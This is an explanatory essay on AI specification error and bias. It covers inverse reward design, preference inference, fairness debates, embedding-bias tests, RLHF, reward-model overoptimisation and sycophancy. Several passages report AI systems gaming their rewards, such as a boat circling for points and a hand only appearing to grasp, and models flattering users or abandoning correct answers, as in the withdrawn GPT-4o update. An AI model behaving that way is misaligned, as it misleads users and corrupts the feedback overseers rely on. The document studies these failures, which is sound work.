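Designers make mistakes when they write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer intended, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and, where possible, to avoid grass. Her training map has no lava, so she does not mention it. When the robot later encounters lava, it may go straight through if it follows her reward literally.

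Let w be the reward Alice intends, v the reward she writes and M the training map. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w), where P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × U(v; w)).

Here U(v; w) is how well a robot that follows v does on the training map, measured by the intended reward w. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is large, she almost always writes one that works well on her map, and if it is zero, she writes them at random.

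Suppose Alice can either penalise grass, in which case the robot takes a dirt path, or ignore it, in which case the robot takes a shortcut across the lawn. Let β be 1:

| What Alice intends | Value of the dirt path | Value of the shortcut | Chance that she penalises grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the grass | 8 | 5 | e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e⁵) = 95% |
| Get there quickly | 8 | 10 | e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e¹⁰) = 12% |

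If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand and the robot finds a penalty for grass in its reward, the probability that Alice wants to protect the grass rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.12), or 89 percent.

Her reward provides no such evidence about lava. The training map has no lava, so whether she hates or loves it doesn't change the value of any route there, and the formula leaves the probabilities for lava unchanged. A zero for lava in her reward means only that she did not have to think about it.

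The robot still has to decide what to do. Suppose that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 to Alice, that the route through it is otherwise worth 10, and that a detour is worth 6:

| If crossing lava is worth | Straight through | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | −10 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| +20 | 30 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 6 |
| Worst case | −10 | 6 |

A robot that maximises average reward will drive into the lava, because lava is worth zero on average, just as it was in the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava.

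They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no sensor for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally. Both did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could easily misclassify lava as the target.

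The table also shows the method's main drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. They expected robots would need to ask their designers questions. The method also works well only if the list of possible rewards includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states another assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. Lenat had no opinion about ships with 101 crew members until his program produced them, so asking him about them beforehand might not have helped.

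### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

These methods infer what people want from what they do, including the rewards they write. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) objected that behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

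Suppose a man smokes every day. He may like smoking and act rationally, hate it and always do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and smoke out of habit. All three accounts fit everything he has ever done and predict that he will smoke tomorrow, so watching him for longer cannot rule any of them out. Any reward fits his behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. Without an assumption about the planner, whatever a machine does for him, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits his behaviour.

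Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails here. They measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account of the smoker has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and the three above contain hardly anything else. A realistic account, in which he enjoys cigarettes, wants to quit and has weak self-control, is longer. Reversing both his desires and the way he acts on them gives a man who has the opposite desires and always defeats them, and this adds only about two minus signs to the realistic account's program. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account the shortest.

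The same problem affects inverse reward design, where β expresses the assumption about mistakes. When β is 1, Alice's penalty for grass raises the probability that she wants to protect the grass from 50 percent to 89 percent. When β is −1, which assumes that she tends to write rewards that work badly for her, the same penalty lowers the probability from 50 percent to 5 percent. Nothing Alice wrote can show which value of β is right.

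Few people would take the backwards Alice seriously, but a more practical difficulty is that people's real mistakes follow patterns. Many programs assume that people choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random. Such a program, after observing someone smoke a thousand cigarettes, would infer that the smoker does not want to quit.

One way to infer what people want from their behaviour is to make better assumptions about how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann recommended this, noting that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that a machine could use. Other researchers had already written programs that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. But machines still can't learn what people want from observation alone, because somebody has to write down a theory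 of human error, and a mistake in that theory is another specification error.

### After language models

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly objected that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying the probabilities of different rewards. It also noted that the solution to the game prescribes a strategy for both players, but designers cannot dictate how users will behave. It nevertheless kept the idea that a central difficulty is conveying the user's intentions to a learning system. In its own approach, one program learns a model of the reward from the user's feedback, and a second program trains using that model.

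Developers of language models took up this approach when they began training on human ratings. As in an assistance game, the ratings are evidence of what people want. But developers usually train the system to score well on the learned reward, rather than to consider a range of possible rewards as it acts. A system trained this way lacks the uncertainty that gave the earlier robot a reason to wait for its owner. However, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of lava as dangerous, so it has far more information about what people want than Alice's robot had.

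*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when people should delegate to an agent whose values differ from theirs, and finds that the agent's greater abilities can sometimes make up for the difference. It assumes that both sides always maximise expected utility, but notes that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for systems based on neural networks.

The meaning of "alignment" also remained in dispute. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that Russell objected to his account of alignment as an oversimplified straw man. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) returns to the principal-agent problem that Shapiro and Schachter started from. He treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

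## Whether bias and specification error are one problem

If value alignment means making machines act on human values, and fairness is one of those values, a biased system seems to be a misaligned one. Amodei and colleagues left fairness out of their five problems in 2016. But in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on assistance games, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, wrote that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems". Other writers soon developed the idea, which fits some cases much better than others.

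### The case for a single problem

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) described bias as part of the larger problem of designing systems that achieve their objectives while staying aligned with society's broader values. These values include privacy and safety as well as fairness, and they can conflict. If the imaginary bank has few records of immigrants, it could collect more to make its model fairer to them, but this would put their privacy at greater risk, which a researcher who studied only fairness might overlook.

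Christian brought the idea to general readers in *The Alignment Problem*, published in October 2020. He said that four years of research went into the book (Polhemus, 2020, *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*). Its three parts are Prophecy, Agency and Normativity. According to Shah's (2020) review, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, the first part covers the boat race and the asthma rule alongside COMPAS, face recognition that failed on minorities, and photo software that labelled black people as gorillas. The second covers reinforcement learning and its roots in psychology, including B. F. Skinner's attempt to teach a pigeon to bowl. The third is about machines that pursue objectives people cannot fully state.

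This order suggests that all the failures in the first part are examples of the problem the third part tries to solve. But the methods Shah lists from the third part, such as imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, were designed to find out what people want, not to compare how a system treats different groups.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, called biased algorithms a form of "social value misalignment" because they do not do what society wants. The same chapter discussed reward hacking as another form of misalignment.

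None of these works sets out the argument step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Bias and specification error are both gaps between what a system does and what people value.
2. Both gaps arise in the specification.
3. One account and one set of methods should therefore serve for both.

All three statements are true of the hospital algorithm, where a better label made the system both fairer and better suited to its purpose. The other cases are less tidy:

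| System | Did it meet its specification? | Did it satisfy its owner? | Whom did it wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Airlines' reservation system | Yes | Yes | Rival airlines, and travellers who expected a neutral ranking |
| St George's admissions program | Yes, it copied the selectors closely | Yes, until outsiders investigated | Women and applicants with non-European names |
| Hospital algorithm that predicted costs | Yes, about equally well for both groups | No, because the stated goal was to find patients in need | Black patients who needed the programme |
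| Boat-racing program | Yes, it scored highly | No | Nobody |
| COMPAS | Partly, since its predictions were only moderately accurate | Yes, its maker defended it | By ProPublica's measure, black defendants who did not reoffend |

The boat and the hospital algorithm are cases of specification error, because neither did what the people responsible for it wanted. Whether St George's is one too depends on what the school wanted from its selectors. Only the hospital algorithm is clearly both biased and badly specified.

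### Whose values

The reservation system is a problem for anyone who defines both failures as gaps between what a system does and what "people" value, because it gave American's managers what they valued but did not do the same for British Airways.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that a machine might follow. He mostly had one person and one machine in mind, but his list also works for a company. The last column below applies it to American's ranking of flights:

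| What the machine follows | One of Gabriel's objections | Was the ranking aligned with American? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Following them literally can defeat their purpose | Yes |
| Intentions | People can intend harm or have the facts wrong | Yes |
| Preferences shown by behaviour | People choose things that harm themselves or others | Yes |
| Preferences of a rational, informed person | Such a person can still have harmful aims | Yes |
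| Interests | People are not entitled to everything that is good for them | Yes, if it brought in bookings |
| Values | People disagree about them, and somebody has to choose | It depends on whose values count |

A machine could therefore be aligned in five of these senses and still be biased. Gabriel's further objection to following preferences was that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, so their preferences can reflect past discrimination. If patients who have always had poor care ask for less care, a system that follows their requests will give them less.

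Roff had made a similar complaint in the 2017 post on Duck of Minerva. She argued that some people have misanthropic preferences and that an assistant that learned to satisfy them would be dangerous, so it has to know when to refuse. She added that somebody must make the moral and political choice of whose preferences a system includes, and said this choice already mattered in criminal sentencing, housing applications and job interviews. A commenter replied that real people's preferences usually include the well-being of others. That is often true, but not always, as the British Airways case shows.

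Those who see bias and specification error as one problem can answer that alignment was always meant to serve more people than a system's owner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield counted everyone affected by a system among the "relevant humans". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) went further and described alignment as a four-way relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer at society's. The reservation system was therefore misaligned by this definition.

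This definition covers both failures, but only by changing what alignment requires. When the boat went in circles, OpenAI could say that it had wanted the boat to do something else, and nobody had reason to argue. But someone has to decide how much a company may favour its own flights before anyone can show that American favoured itself "disproportionately". Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias left the same question open with the word "unfairly".

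One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's own proposals shows how easy it is to overlook the wider group of people. Economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm to the agent", because a manager who keeps all the profit has a reason to consider everything that affects it. Similarly, a photo-tagging program could receive rewards for the whole company's results, including advertising revenue and staff recruitment, as well as for correct tags. Labelling black people as gorillas would probably have hurt those results, so the rewards would have discouraged it. But if an insulted group's anger didn't hurt the company's results, the insult would lower the program's rewards only if employees or shareholders objected.

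Counting everyone's values equally does not settle the matter either. Suppose a county asks its residents to choose a rule for a risk tool like COMPAS. A third rank equal error rates first, equal predictive values second and a single cut-off last. Another third rank equal predictive values first, a single cut-off second and equal error rates last. The rest rank a single cut-off first, equal error rates second and equal predictive values last. Whichever rule the county adopts, two-thirds of residents will prefer a particular alternative: equal error rates over equal predictive values, equal predictive values over a single cut-off, and a single cut-off over equal error rates.

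The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite his work and accept that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgment about which values to pursue, which will inevitably be misaligned with some people's values. Osoba and colleagues also admit that the people affected by a system may not share a controlling value, and that researchers have done little work on how to reach compromises.

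### What alignment researchers mean by values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines whether alignment researchers explain what they mean by values. Starting from four influential papers, the team found 576 later papers that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that were about value alignment. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent did not refer to any specific group whose values a system should follow.

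These figures support Gabriel's and Roff's complaints, but the choice of starting papers may have skewed them. All four helped to establish training on human ratings, and papers that build on that method are likely to treat values as preferences. A sample that started from work on assistance games or fairness might have given different figures.

The readers also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85 percent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70. Readers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two readers will often agree by chance if most papers get the same answer. A standard measure that corrects for this, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, gave only 0.22. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. Still, most of these papers probably did leave open whose values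 they meant, since it would take a great many misreadings to turn 91 percent into a minority.

### Harms that begin outside the specification

Another part of the unifying argument is that both kinds of gap arise in the specification. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of Amodei and colleagues' five problems against real events and concluded that the usual vocabulary is too focused on what the developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions.

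In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian. Uber expected the software to fail sometimes, so it had put a human operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

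Uber's safety procedures provided for checks on operators, but managers neglected those checks. So even if the procedures count as part of the specification, as someone who sees bias and specification error as one problem could argue, this failure was not an error in the specification. Either a different software objective or a manager who checked what the operator was doing might have saved the woman's life.

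Some harms happen before a system does anything. Raji and Dobbe mention poorly paid workers who label disturbing images, and people whose faces end up in training data without their consent. A face recognition system could do exactly what everyone wanted even though building it wronged these people. These harms are not gaps between a system's behaviour and people's values, so they count against the first step of the argument as well as the second.

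Another of their cases is really a specification error. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. Because privacy law put patient records out of reach, the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The guidelines were a poor proxy for clinical experience. Raji and Dobbe's examples therefore show that many harms begin outside the specification, but not that the specification usually plays no part.

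Osoba and colleagues favoured the unifying view but partly agreed with this criticism. They wanted researchers to assess whole institutions, because even a faultless program can produce bad results in use. In one of their examples, child welfare workers received a more accurate tool for spotting high-risk cases but overruled it more often than its record justified.

They also cite simulations in which predictive policing goes wrong because of how police use it. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police recorded 11 crimes in one last month and 10 in the other. The software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records another 10 crimes there. The totals are now 21 and 10. A month later they are 31 and 10, and the patrol will never visit the second district. The original records were almost right, but using them to assign the patrol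 made the later totals badly wrong.

The distinction between faults in a model and faults in the organisation around it remains in use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, and separates technical failures from misuse, bad incentives and weak governance so that remedies can address what allowed the harm.

### Specifications as incomplete contracts

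Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focused on the specification for a different reason. They compared it to a contract. In economics, a complete contract states what each party must do and receive in every possible situation, and real contracts are almost never complete. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, even though it looks complete, because it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or the buyer's right to refuse rotten peas.

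Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found similar reasons for gaps in contracts and in rewards. People cannot think of everything, and working out more terms takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some things that matter, just as known methods cannot train some objectives. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. They concluded that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models and calls complete contracts "practically infeasible" for AI systems.

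If every specification is incomplete, an investigator can find a gap in the specification behind any failure, including Uber's. This defends the claim that both problems arise in the specification, but makes it less informative. The gap was also present every day that the car hit no one, so it cannot fully explain the collision.

The comparison is more useful for explaining how gaps get filled. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and does not mention the vase in the way. The worker walks round the vase because she knows she could lose money, her job or her good name if she broke it. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such added term, so it knocks the vase over.

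The same law and custom protect people from discrimination. The imaginary bank's contract with a loan officer may say only that she earns a bonus for loans that borrowers repay, but she still may not turn people away because of their race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore thought that machines would need a way to consult the norms around them, as people do. If that worked, one method could keep machines from breaking the vase and from discriminating against loan applicants.

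Consulting a community's norms would work less well where the norms are the problem. The program that applied the British Nationality Act treated the children of unmarried fathers differently because it followed the law faithfully. Norms also conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, and that the patients believe breaking the vase will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The two researchers did not want designers to build in one community's answers to such questions, but a machine that can consult several communities still has to choose which to follow.

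### When one remedy will not do

A device that conveyed an owner's purpose to a machine perfectly would correct every specification error, including those that cause bias, but it would leave other biases in place. The boat would finish the race, and the hospital algorithm would look for patients in need. American's reservation system would still favour American, perhaps more effectively, because its owner wanted it to. In Broward County, the device could convey a demand for equal error rates or for equal predictive values, but it could not make the two compatible.

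Fairness methods have the opposite limitation. Equalising error rates between groups would not have corrected the boat's behaviour, because the race involved no groups of people.

Some methods for learning what people want could create bias. Inverse reinforcement learning automates roughly what Geoffrey Franglen did by hand at St George's, so it might well have learned the selectors' preference for white men. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a larger example, the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's judgments about trade-offs that self-driving cars might face. In poorer countries, people tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. A car that learned from these answers would match what people said but be biased against the poor.

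Gabriel also doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and later load whatever values society chooses. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. It is harder to see how such a system would reliably respect rights, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. For example, if a bank's system gains points for profit and loses 5 points for each applicant it rejects because of race, it will discriminate whenever doing so gains more than 5 points. A right not to suffer discrimination would rule this out however much profit it brought. A method developed to fix specification errors, such as a boat going in circles, may therefore be poor at protecting people's rights.

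### Auditing the target

The unifiers' best reply is that describing bias and specification error in the same way lets people use methods from one field in the other, even if the two are not the same thing. The most useful of these methods may be to audit the choice of target (the quantity that a system predicts or maximises) before asking how well the system achieves it.

An auditor takes the cases that score highest on the target and examines them with a second measure. For the boat, these are the runs with the most points, and the auditor counts how many finished the race. For the hospital algorithm, they are the patients with the highest predicted costs, and the auditor counts their illnesses. To look for bias, the auditor adds a step and compares the second measure across groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

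Osoba and colleagues proposed to extend fairness audits from single programs to every decision in an institution. Virginia's two risk scores for sentencing illustrate why this helps. The first, introduced in 1994, was meant to divert the lowest-risk quarter of offenders from prison. The second, added in 1999, was meant partly to identify high-risk sex offenders, whose sentences judges could then increase as much as threefold. An offender scored too high could lose a chance to avoid prison under the first, but have his sentence tripled under the second. An auditor who compared only the scores' error rates would miss this difference.

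Another method that works for both problems comes from economics. Paying teachers for test scores leads them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less than they could. A self-driving car with a weaker reward for speed has less reason to cut in front of other drivers. Similarly, a bank that cannot measure how fairly its officers treat applicants might stop paying them for the number of loans they make.

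It is harder to show that researchers needed the shared description to find these methods. Mullainathan and Obermeyer drew on Kerr, and Jacobs and Wallach drew on the social sciences. Both pairs could have done so without describing bias as misalignment. An audit of the target also depends on somebody wanting the result. American's managers could have checked whether their system put the most convenient flights first, but they had built it to sell American's own flights.

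## Language models trained on human text and human ratings

A language model can both miss its developers' purpose and treat groups unfairly. The boat-racing program had only the first problem, since it wronged nobody, and American's reservation system had only the second, since it did what its owner wanted. A language model can have both because developers specify what they want in two ways. They first train it to predict an enormous amount of text that other people wrote, which can pass on the writers' prejudices. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, which can reward answers that only look good.

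### Text as a specification nobody wrote

A language model learns to predict the next word. It is trained to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose "the nurse said that" occurs 100 times in the text, followed by "she" 60 times and "he" 40 times. The model scores best if it gives "she" a probability of 60 percent. Nobody chose that figure, but the text works as a specification, and any other figure counts as an error. If a developer then has the model always write the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, so its output will be more one-sided than the text.

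Researchers first measured such patterns in a simpler tool, the word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to" by arithmetic.

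*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that the same arithmetic produced the analogy in its title. The embedding was trained on Google News articles, which one might have hoped would show little gender bias because professional journalists wrote them. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. They also automatically generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and had ten American crowd workers judge each pair. For 29 of the pairs, such as nurse and surgeon, at least half the workers saw a stereotype.

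The embedding put "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man" because it drew on all the other words that appear around "nurse". Counting phrases would not have shown this association, since "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual.

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan turned such comparisons into a standard test. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people respond to words. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, each of their ten tests uses four lists. Two contain targets, such as male and female names, and two contain attributes, such as words about careers and words about family. Each name w gets a score:

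s(w) = average cosine of w with the career words − average cosine of w with the family words.

If "John" averages 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is 0.10. If "Amy" has the reverse, its score is −0.10. The size of the association is then

d = (average s of male names − average s of female names) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names.

To rule out chance, researchers shuffle the names between the two lists many times and count how often a gap as large appears.

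*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports that career words were closer to male names and family words closer to female ones. Names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans were. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the test consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had found in people. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) says that the vectors came from 840 billion words of text, and that Caliskan and her colleagues also compared occupations with official US employment figures. The more women worked in an occupation, the closer its name was to female names.

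These results are not morally equivalent. The last is a fairly accurate record of who does which job, while the one about African American names looks like prejudice. The test also found that flowers are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects are, which harms nobody. It measures all three associations with the same statistic, d, so a large d shows an association but not necessarily unfair bias as Friedman and Nissenbaum defined it. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that d also mixes prejudice people state openly with prejudice they may not know they have.

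Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove the associations. They combined ten pairs such as "she" and "he" into one gender direction, g. From each word w that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part that lay along g, which leaves

w − (w · g)g,

and rescaled the result to length 1. In a toy embedding with one number for gender and one for medicine, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). The procedure changes it to (0, 1), which is equally far from "she" and "he". "Mother" and "father" remain different, because gender is part of what they mean.

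They knew that gender also affects how neutral words relate to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of this structure survives the treatment, because stereotyped words that are no longer close to "she" are still close to each other. They had a program sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9 percent of the time before the treatment and 92.5 percent of the time afterwards.

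### What 146 papers meant by bias

It is hard to judge whether such a repair has succeeded without first saying what was wrong. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and found that most did not examine what "bias" meant. In 16 percent, the stated reasons for the work were vague or missing. In 32 percent, the researchers had no apparent moral concern and often wanted only to improve performance.

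The papers used "racial bias" to mean different things, including the link between African American names and unpleasant words, and software's tendency to rate tweets as more offensive if they had features of African American English. The first concerns the people a text is about and the second concerns the people who write it, so a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to suggest that stereotypes could spread into tasks such as résumé screening, without checking whether they did.

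Among others, they quoted Bolukbasi and colleagues, who imagined a search for computer science students that ranks John's web page above Mary's because "John" is closer to the vocabulary of computing. The example is hypothetical, though it could happen.

Researchers can reasonably answer that an embedding has many possible uses, and that someone has to document a pattern before anyone can know its effects. But they could then report an association and reserve the word "bias" for cases where they can say who is harmed and how. Blodgett and colleagues also considered representational harms serious in themselves, so a researcher who thinks a stereotype is insulting can say so without supposing that an employer will act on it. Their complaint closely resembles the later finding by Smart and colleagues that most papers on value alignment never said what they meant by values.

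### Ratings as a specification

A model trained only to predict text is an unreliable assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers could write a rule against this, but they have no formula for a good answer, so they ask people to judge which answers are good.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method that most developers later built on. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one in which a simulated robot came closer to doing what they wanted. One program learned to predict these choices, and a second, which controlled the robot, used the predictions as its reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a definition of a backflip.

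The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same work. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth, without changing the training method.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model trained to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r so that

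P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88 percent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise

r(answer) − β log(p_new ÷ p_old),

where p_old is the probability of the answer before this last stage and p_new its probability now. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. If β is 0.02 and training makes an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.09 points.

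Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Even within this group, two contractors agreed only about 73 percent of the time.

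The specification also changed between training and final evaluation. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness when producing the training data, but put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished model still invented facts and usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned using human ratings, produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of social bias. The ratings brought the model much closer to what its users asked for but left the stereotypes it had learned from text roughly unchanged, which suggests that one remedy may not fix both specification error and bias.

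### How far a reward model can be pushed

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, and the penalty for drifting is there because training can exploit the proxy's mistakes. In their 2022 paper on overoptimisation, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how soon this happens. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the large one.

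The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. Gao and colleagues described the strength of this selection by a distance,

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the quality of the chosen answer, according to the large model, roughly followed the curve d(α − βd). Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, and the quality of an unselected answer set at zero, the curve gives:

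| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Quality of the chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

As the list grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising on average, because a longer list has a higher maximum. But quality peaked at about 150 answers, and the answer chosen from 60,000 was hardly better than the one chosen from four. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). With larger reward models, optimisation could go further before quality fell. The penalty for drifting worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model drifted, but did not produce better answers at the same distance.

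Random error in the scores, the regressional mechanism, cannot explain the whole curve if the errors are normally distributed. Quality falls only when selection reaches answers that the reward model badly overrates, which fits the extremal mechanism better. The experiment is limited because its "true" quality came from another model. It shows what happens when a weaker model stands in for a stronger one, and people may have weaknesses that neither model shared.

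### Telling users what they want to hear

A model that copied the raters' judgments perfectly would also reward whatever the raters wrongly like. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They found that five assistants trained on human ratings rated an argument more favourably if the user said they liked it. The assistants also often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

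The researchers then looked at about 15,000 choices people had made between pairs of answers. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the ratings are not its only cause.

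Developers who train models on human ratings reward approval while hoping for truth, which is the kind of mistake Kerr described. Correct answers often please people, but making an answer more pleasing, for example by padding it, does not make it more correct. These cases may not all be specification errors, however. A user who asks for encouragement may want the flattering answer he gets, and a company that wants users to return may want the model to give such answers.

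In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, after the public noticed that the model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that previously held sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch checks and released the update anyway.

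Users give a thumbs-up when they read an answer, before they see the consequences of any bad advice in it. The training signal is therefore subject to the delay that Wiener worried about. An auditor would have wanted a second measure alongside the user ratings. The expert testers provided one, but OpenAI gave the user ratings more weight.

Sycophancy persists. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the safety company Gray Swan publishes its tests of new models, gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0 percent in November 2026.

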